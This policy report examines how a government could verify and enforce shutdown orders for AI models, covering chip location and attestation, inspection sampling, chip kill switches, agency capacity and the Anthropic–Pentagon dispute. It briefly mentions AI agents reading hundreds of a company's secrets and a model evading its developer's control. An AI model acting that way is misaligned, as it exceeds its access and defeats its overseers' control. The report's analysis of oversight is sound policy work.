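A trusted server can help establish a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip makes using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explained the method in September 2025, after a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

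Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers monitor their chips and can report where they are. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million in 2023 alone, so this is a small share of the total. A chip's location also doesn't show which model it is running.

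An attestation is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the chip or what it is running. The chip first uses secure boot to check that its basic software is an approved version. That software can then record the fingerprint of any model the chip loads and sign the record with the chip's secret key. If the signature and software are sound, an agency could learn which models a company had run without seeing their weights.

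A ban on one fingerprint would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight slightly gives the file a new fingerprint and leaves the model's behaviour almost the same. An agency would do better to list the models it permits and treat any other model as a possible violation. Kimpson's detector works on the same principle.

Chipmakers already sell products with some of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. It is doubtful that the features would withstand a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

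### On-site inspection

Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the developer's purchase records, confirm that particular machines have no power, and seal them. They can also install cameras to show whether anyone returns to a sealed machine. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear inspectorate, one by one with possible AI equivalents. Baker and colleagues recommend the IAEA practice of checking a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

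Inspection is the most practical method for an order that covers all the chips at a site. If the order covers one model, inspectors have to examine running machines, and they need some of the technical methods above to interpret what they see. They might also see equipment and layouts that the developer keeps secret. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and the host country's staff accompany them throughout their visits.

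| Method | What it can prove | What it misses | Trade secrets it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Which rented machines were on, and when | Which model they ran; machines elsewhere | Amount and timing of computing | Records exist; no standard way to use them for stop orders |
| Power readings | Signs of training; a limit on hidden work | Possibly a banned model answering questions | How busy the site is | Tested in simulation and on one chip |
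| Network recording | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Results that stay on site; secret links | Little from fingerprints; much if the verifier sees the original data | Proposed designs |
| Repeating samples | That the declared model gave the logged answers | Work left out of the log | Weights, code and users' data, unless both sides guard the computers | Research stage |
| Chip location | Roughly where a chip is | What it is running; chips outside the system | Locations of data centres | In limited commercial use |
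| Chip attestation | Which software and model a chip loaded | Older or hacked chips | Little, if it contains only fingerprints | Some features on sale; security unproven |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present, off or sealed | Unknown sites; changes after the visit | Layout and equipment | Usable now for a full shutdown |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could combine several of these methods to verify a shutdown. None of them can prove that a developer has no spare copy of the weights. A copy fits on a few storage drives and uses no power until someone runs it, so an agency has to look for the computing a restarted model would need.

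### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips in a data centre instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips are still running a forbidden model, each chip chosen has a 95% chance of being one that is doing permitted work. The chance that all 59 chips in a sample are doing permitted work is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Checking 59 chips therefore has a just over 95% chance of finding at least one that is running the forbidden model.

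For a large site, this number depends heavily on the share of chips running the forbidden model and on how reliable each check is, but hardly at all on the total number of chips.

| Share of chips running the forbidden model | Checks needed for 95% detection | Checks needed if each check misses half of the violations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last row describes a realistic danger. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, or about a dozen eight-chip servers. That might be enough for a small research team to keep using a large model. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a secret internal service of this size could easily be smaller than what those methods were meant to catch.

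The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose at random and that the company cannot react. With an hour's warning, staff could remove the model from every chip. The eight chips in one server usually run the same model, so checking all of them counts as little more than one check. Inspectors who check whole servers because it is easier therefore need to check 59 randomly chosen servers.

An inspection visit covers only one moment. If a company ran the forbidden model on one day in ten, a surprise visit on a random day would miss it 90% of the time, however many chips the inspectors examined. They would need 29 visits to have a 95% chance of arriving on at least one of those days. If they worked, continuous sensors or chip records would be far more efficient.

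### Sites that are not on the list

Sampling works only if the list of chips is complete. Suppose a developer obeys the order at a declared site with 100,000 chips but runs the forbidden model on 5,000 chips at an undeclared site. Inspectors could examine every chip at the declared site and find nothing. If the list had included both sites, inspectors checking 59 chips at random from the full list would have had about a 94% chance of finding the violation.

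An agency therefore needs other evidence about where the chips are. It could compare the developer's list with chipmakers' sales, cloud bills, electricity contracts and company accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest following chips from the factory to their destruction and checking the location and owner of a random sample. Chips that companies bought before such a system began would be hard to trace.

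Knowing who owns a chip may not be enough, because the owner can rent it to someone else. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted American chips through data centres in other countries. A developer under a stop order could similarly rent chips in the name of a subsidiary or a friendly company. Some models also run on hardware that trackers tend to leave out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, assesses ways to track specialised AI chips but leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors for later research.

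Training a new frontier model in secret would be hard, because it takes a huge site and many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, as Baker and colleagues point out, and any of them could have revealed the project. Running a finished model needs far fewer chips and perhaps only a handful of staff, so continuing to run one may be both the easiest way to break a stop order and the hardest to detect.

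### Switches built into chips

A switch inside the chip could stop a model even at a site that inspectors did not know about. One design is offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permission. An agency that controlled the permissions could let them expire, and a chip with a weekly licence would then stop within a week, whoever was using it.

A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would check what the AI chip was doing and could block work that broke agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is an overview of the idea written for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building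 this processor into new chips, adding it to existing ones or relying on changes to the chips' internal software. No frontier AI chip on sale in late 2026 is publicly known to contain a full flexHEG.

The main argument for such switches is that they would not depend on the developer's cooperation or on a complete list of its sites. They could also stop a thief from running stolen weights on the chips they covered. But to stop a single model, the chip would have to recognise that model even after someone had altered or disguised it, which is an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, an agency might have to stop all the work on the chip.

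Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has argued strongly against building kill switches and backdoors into chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes its slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such features would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption that officials could unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

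The security argument against putting a remote off switch in every chip is strong. A single flaw could let an attacker disable chips in hospitals, banks and data centres around the world, and the chipmaker might be unable to repair it. A government could also misuse the switch against a company it disliked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hostile use and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a version in which the chip's owner issues the licences and the verifier can see but not refuse them. This would reveal hidden chips without giving anyone a remote switch. For an American developer that rents American servers, a court order to the cloud company would be a safer way to stop a model than a switch in every chip.

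Congress is considering a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites a passage stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. The bill could help uncover hidden sites overseas, but it would not reveal what chips in the United States were running.

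A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for decades.

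The industry's position on tracking has shifted. In March a trade association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He said Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not confirm it. On 30 November, days before its chief executive testified to Congress about chip smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence.

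Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it connected. The bill could create the kind of switch that the Chip Security Act leaves out, depending on who issued the licences and whether they could expire.

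## Whether the agency can be relied on to use the power well

Technical checks can show that a model has stopped, but officials still have to decide which models to stop and when. They need enough staff to notice a danger and enough evidence to judge it. They also need a reputation for fairness, because companies are more likely to obey orders they consider legitimate. In 2026 American agencies had problems with all three.

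### CISA's staff and existing powers

CISA would have to carry out the AI Kill Switch Act after losing about a third of its workforce. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that roughly 1,000 people left in the first months of President Trump's second term. According to an internal memo, virtually all of the agency's senior officials were among them.

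The administration has since begun to rebuild the agency's staff. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even 600 new people would be far fewer than the number who left. Security clearances also slow hiring, and about 250 prospective hires were waiting for one in September. Meanwhile, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut $385 million and about 867 positions from the agency. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the nominee to lead the agency, Michael LoSapio, would not tell senators whether he would ask for more money.

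Headcount is a poor guide to whether CISA could recognise a dangerous model, and there is no public count of its staff who understand frontier AI. In September, House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to compare its workforce and skills with its duties, including those concerning AI, and report within a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the agency 90 days to write binding rules for developers.

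CISA has experience of telling users to disconnect a product, but not of making the manufacturer shut it down. Federal law lets DHS send emergency directives to civilian federal agencies when a threat endangers their computer systems. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, CISA issued a directive telling agencies to disconnect the program or turn it off. A similar directive could make civilian agencies, and contractors that run systems for them, stop using an AI model. It could not bind the military or the intelligence services, or make a developer withdraw the model from other customers.

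CISA can still spot some threats early. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a critic of the cuts, said at LoSapio's hearing that the agency had identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed people who needed to know. But the government learned of the weakness in Fable 5 from Amazon, and Hugging Face was the first to announce the July break-in. A smaller CISA would depend even more on companies for such warnings.

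### Homeland Security or Commerce

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the stop power to the Department of Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Commerce's main advantage is its testers at CAISI, who have evaluated dozens of models and know the developers' engineers. A Homeland Security Secretary would have to ask another department whether a model was as dangerous as a report claimed.

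DHS is better suited than Commerce to use the power when an attack is already under way. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps victims respond to break-ins and works with power and water companies, so it is better placed to judge what would fail if a model suddenly went offline. Commerce exists partly to promote American business, so it could be reluctant to stop a successful product. S&P Global (2026) reports that Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

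Keeping the testers and the enforcers in different departments might also encourage developers to be candid. A company may hesitate to give CAISI early access to a model if CAISI's department can use the results to shut the model down. In American aviation, one agency investigates crashes and another regulates airlines. But Commerce has effectively had both roles since June, and no developer is publicly known to have withdrawn from CAISI's testing. Fear of another order may explain this as much as trust in the testers does.

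Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary but would not need a CAISI assessment. An order issued without an assessment could be based on weak evidence, but new tests could take days. Congress could avoid much of that delay by giving CISA standing access to CAISI's earlier results.

### How officials reached the June decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the most detailed official account of the order against Anthropic when he testified to a House committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether a warning from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the warning. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments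 were CAISI's job.

His answer doesn't make clear what CAISI had found by then. If the assessment began with Amazon's reported warning, the testers had only about a day before the order. That may have been long enough to reproduce the jailbreak, but hardly long enough to check thoroughly whether other models posed the same danger. Anthropic says CAISI later called even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, BIS may have acted before the government's own testers had reached a view.

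Members of both parties objected to how BIS had acted. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

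The government had published no standard for how strong a model's safeguards must be, so Anthropic could not have checked Fable 5 against one before launch. As Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users in his letter but did not explain which of their activities the models would help. Anthropic also had no hearing. Companies can appeal many BIS decisions under export rules, but the appeal goes to the head of BIS, and the Export Control Reform Act rules out most ordinary court review. A company can still argue in court that an order is unconstitutional or clearly exceeds the agency's powers.

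Officials had a good reason not to publish the details of a jailbreak, since attackers could have copied it. That reason did not apply to telling Anthropic, which already had Amazon's findings. Commerce could have told the company in confidence what it considered dangerous and what fix would be enough.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When BIS sent its letter, the administration had already been in conflict with Anthropic for months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its contractual limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

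On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms or be labeled a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its models without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with it. DHS leaders ordered a block on their own staff's access to Anthropic's tools, which the department might one day have to judge.

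The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after both announcements. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic lacks the access to do this once the Pentagon has installed a model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By spring the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's newer models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

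On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misused a statute about adversaries. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

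A month later the government won a parallel case over Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under a second statute, which covers risks from "any person" and not just from an adversary. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It accepted the concern that Claude might refuse a task during an operation, whatever Anthropic's intentions.

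The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court attributed the designation to the contract term Anthropic had refused and saw no connection to the company's public advocacy. The court held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's procedures beforehand was harmless. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

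Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Challenges to stop orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to this same court. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. It could refuse to suspend a stop order for similar reasons. A refusal would help DHS in a real emergency, but it would also leave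 a mistaken or vindictive order in force for months. Judges might look harder at an order that takes a product away from everyone, though, since this case concerned only what the military buys.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government exclude American suppliers whose limits on use conflict with government needs. A developer could therefore lose government business if officials judge that it restricts its model too much, and lose the whole product if officials in the same administration judge that it restricts the model too little.

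### Objections to a DHS stop power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that DHS could act quickly enough in a cyberattack, and he also thinks the AI Kill Switch Act could make companies less careful. He told Reason that regulation tends to create a "false baseline of safety", a minimum standard that everyone tries to meet and nobody tries to exceed. This can happen when inspectors use a checklist, but the bill sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report incidents, which gives them no obvious reason to weaken other safeguards. Several developers weakened their voluntary promises in 2026 without any such law.

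The sponsors answer the concern about speed by saying that no law currently requires developers to keep a working means of shutdown. Their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), also promises incident reports and preserved records, so that officials learn from failures. A company with a tested switch could use it before DHS heard of the problem. The sponsors do not explain how DHS would find out in time if a company stayed silent.

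Disruption is a more practical objection. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a model's sudden disappearance could stop business processes overnight. The article adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. The sponsors reply that the response would start with a slowdown and end with a full shutdown only if necessary. Slowing a model would help if it is making too many mistakes, but it would be less useful if the model is breaking into other computers, because a slower attack may still succeed.

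Thierer also fears political abuse. Reason notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly over concerns that government control of the internet could threaten speech. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that accepts the need for some power to restrict models, shares Thierer's worry. It says a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's product while a rival his family had invested in released its own.

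The sponsors say their bill improves on the June order because it would give the government "clear authority and process". It requires an incident and a report to Congress, and it provides a route to court. But its definition of lost control is so broad that a hostile official could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer. The president can also dismiss the two officials whom the Secretary would have to consult, so neither could be expected to resist a president who wanted to punish a company.

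Thierer also argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law does not govern Chinese systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replied in the sponsors' announcement that brakes are what let cars go fast, meaning that customers will trust systems their makers can stop. That may be true of hospitals and banks, but he offered no evidence that a stop switch controlled by the government rather than the company would attract customers.

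### An administration that would not use the power

Officials could also fail in the opposite way, by doing nothing after a clear warning. In September, Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. A Homeland Security Secretary who shared that view, or feared contradicting it, might be slow to act on a report of lost control. In Congress, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy to mandate AI kill switches, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

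The administration's behaviour has been less consistent than its words. It spent its first year dismantling the previous government's AI safety measures, as Axios described, and then imposed the June controls. Its readiness to act may depend on the kind of danger. Officials acted within about a day when they feared a model would help hackers. They might respond very differently to a model that had started to evade its developer's control but had not yet harmed anyone.

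Courts offer little protection against an agency's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The AI Kill Switch Act allows the Secretary to issue an order but doesn't require it. The Act's report to Congress comes after an order, so if DHS ignored an incident, the public might never learn that it could have acted.

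An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms might be less exposed to the president's wishes. But recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened presidents' power to dismiss agency heads, so its independence could be fragile. Independence also doesn't guarantee that an agency will use its power well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, itself an independent agency, let the Davis-Besse plant keep running partly to spare the owner expense.

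### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Most safeguards against abuse need not delay a shutdown, because officials can do the work before an emergency or soon after the order.

| Safeguard | Worry it answers | Delay before the model stops | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard for dangerous models and weak safeguards | Arbitrary or political orders | None, if officials write it in advance | Goes out of date as models improve |
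| CAISI assessment before an order | Misjudgement | Hours to days, or less if CAISI already knows the model | CAISI may never have seen an internal model |
| Written reasons for the company | Misjudgement; suspicion of bad motives | Perhaps a few hours | Officials may have to withhold secret evidence |
| Hearing before an order | Misjudgement; unfair procedure | Days or weeks | Too slow for an attack in progress |
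| Hearing soon after an order | Misjudgement; unfair procedure | None | The company loses revenue while it waits |
| Automatic expiry unless officials renew the order | Political use; indefinite shutdowns | None | The danger may last longer than the order |
| Graduated measures and tested backups | Disruption of services | Little, unless the first measure fails | Some customers will have no backup |
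| Deadline for a decision on every incident report | Failure to act | None; it may speed up a stop | Officials can still decide to do nothing |

The hardest choice is whether to require a hearing before an order. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's secrets within hours of an alarm, so two days' notice before an order would have been far too long. When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June, no attack was known to be under way. A two-day written exchange would have carried some risk, since others might have found the same jailbreak, but it would have let both sides test the evidence.

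American constitutional law already makes a similar distinction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. Under that decision, the government normally has to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before labelling it a security threat, unless officials can give a specific reason for urgency. Congress could write the same rule into the AI Kill Switch Act. DHS could then stop a model before hearing from the company only if it explained in the order why it could not wait.

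Inaction needs a different remedy. Congress could require DHS to decide within, say, 72 hours of each serious incident report whether to issue an order, and to send its reasons to the committees that oversee it, which include members of both parties. Officials would then have to sign any decision to leave a model running. This would add work for CISA, whose reduced staff might receive thousands of trivial reports under the bill's present definitions. A narrower definition of lost control would reduce that work and also make it harder to issue a politically motivated order.
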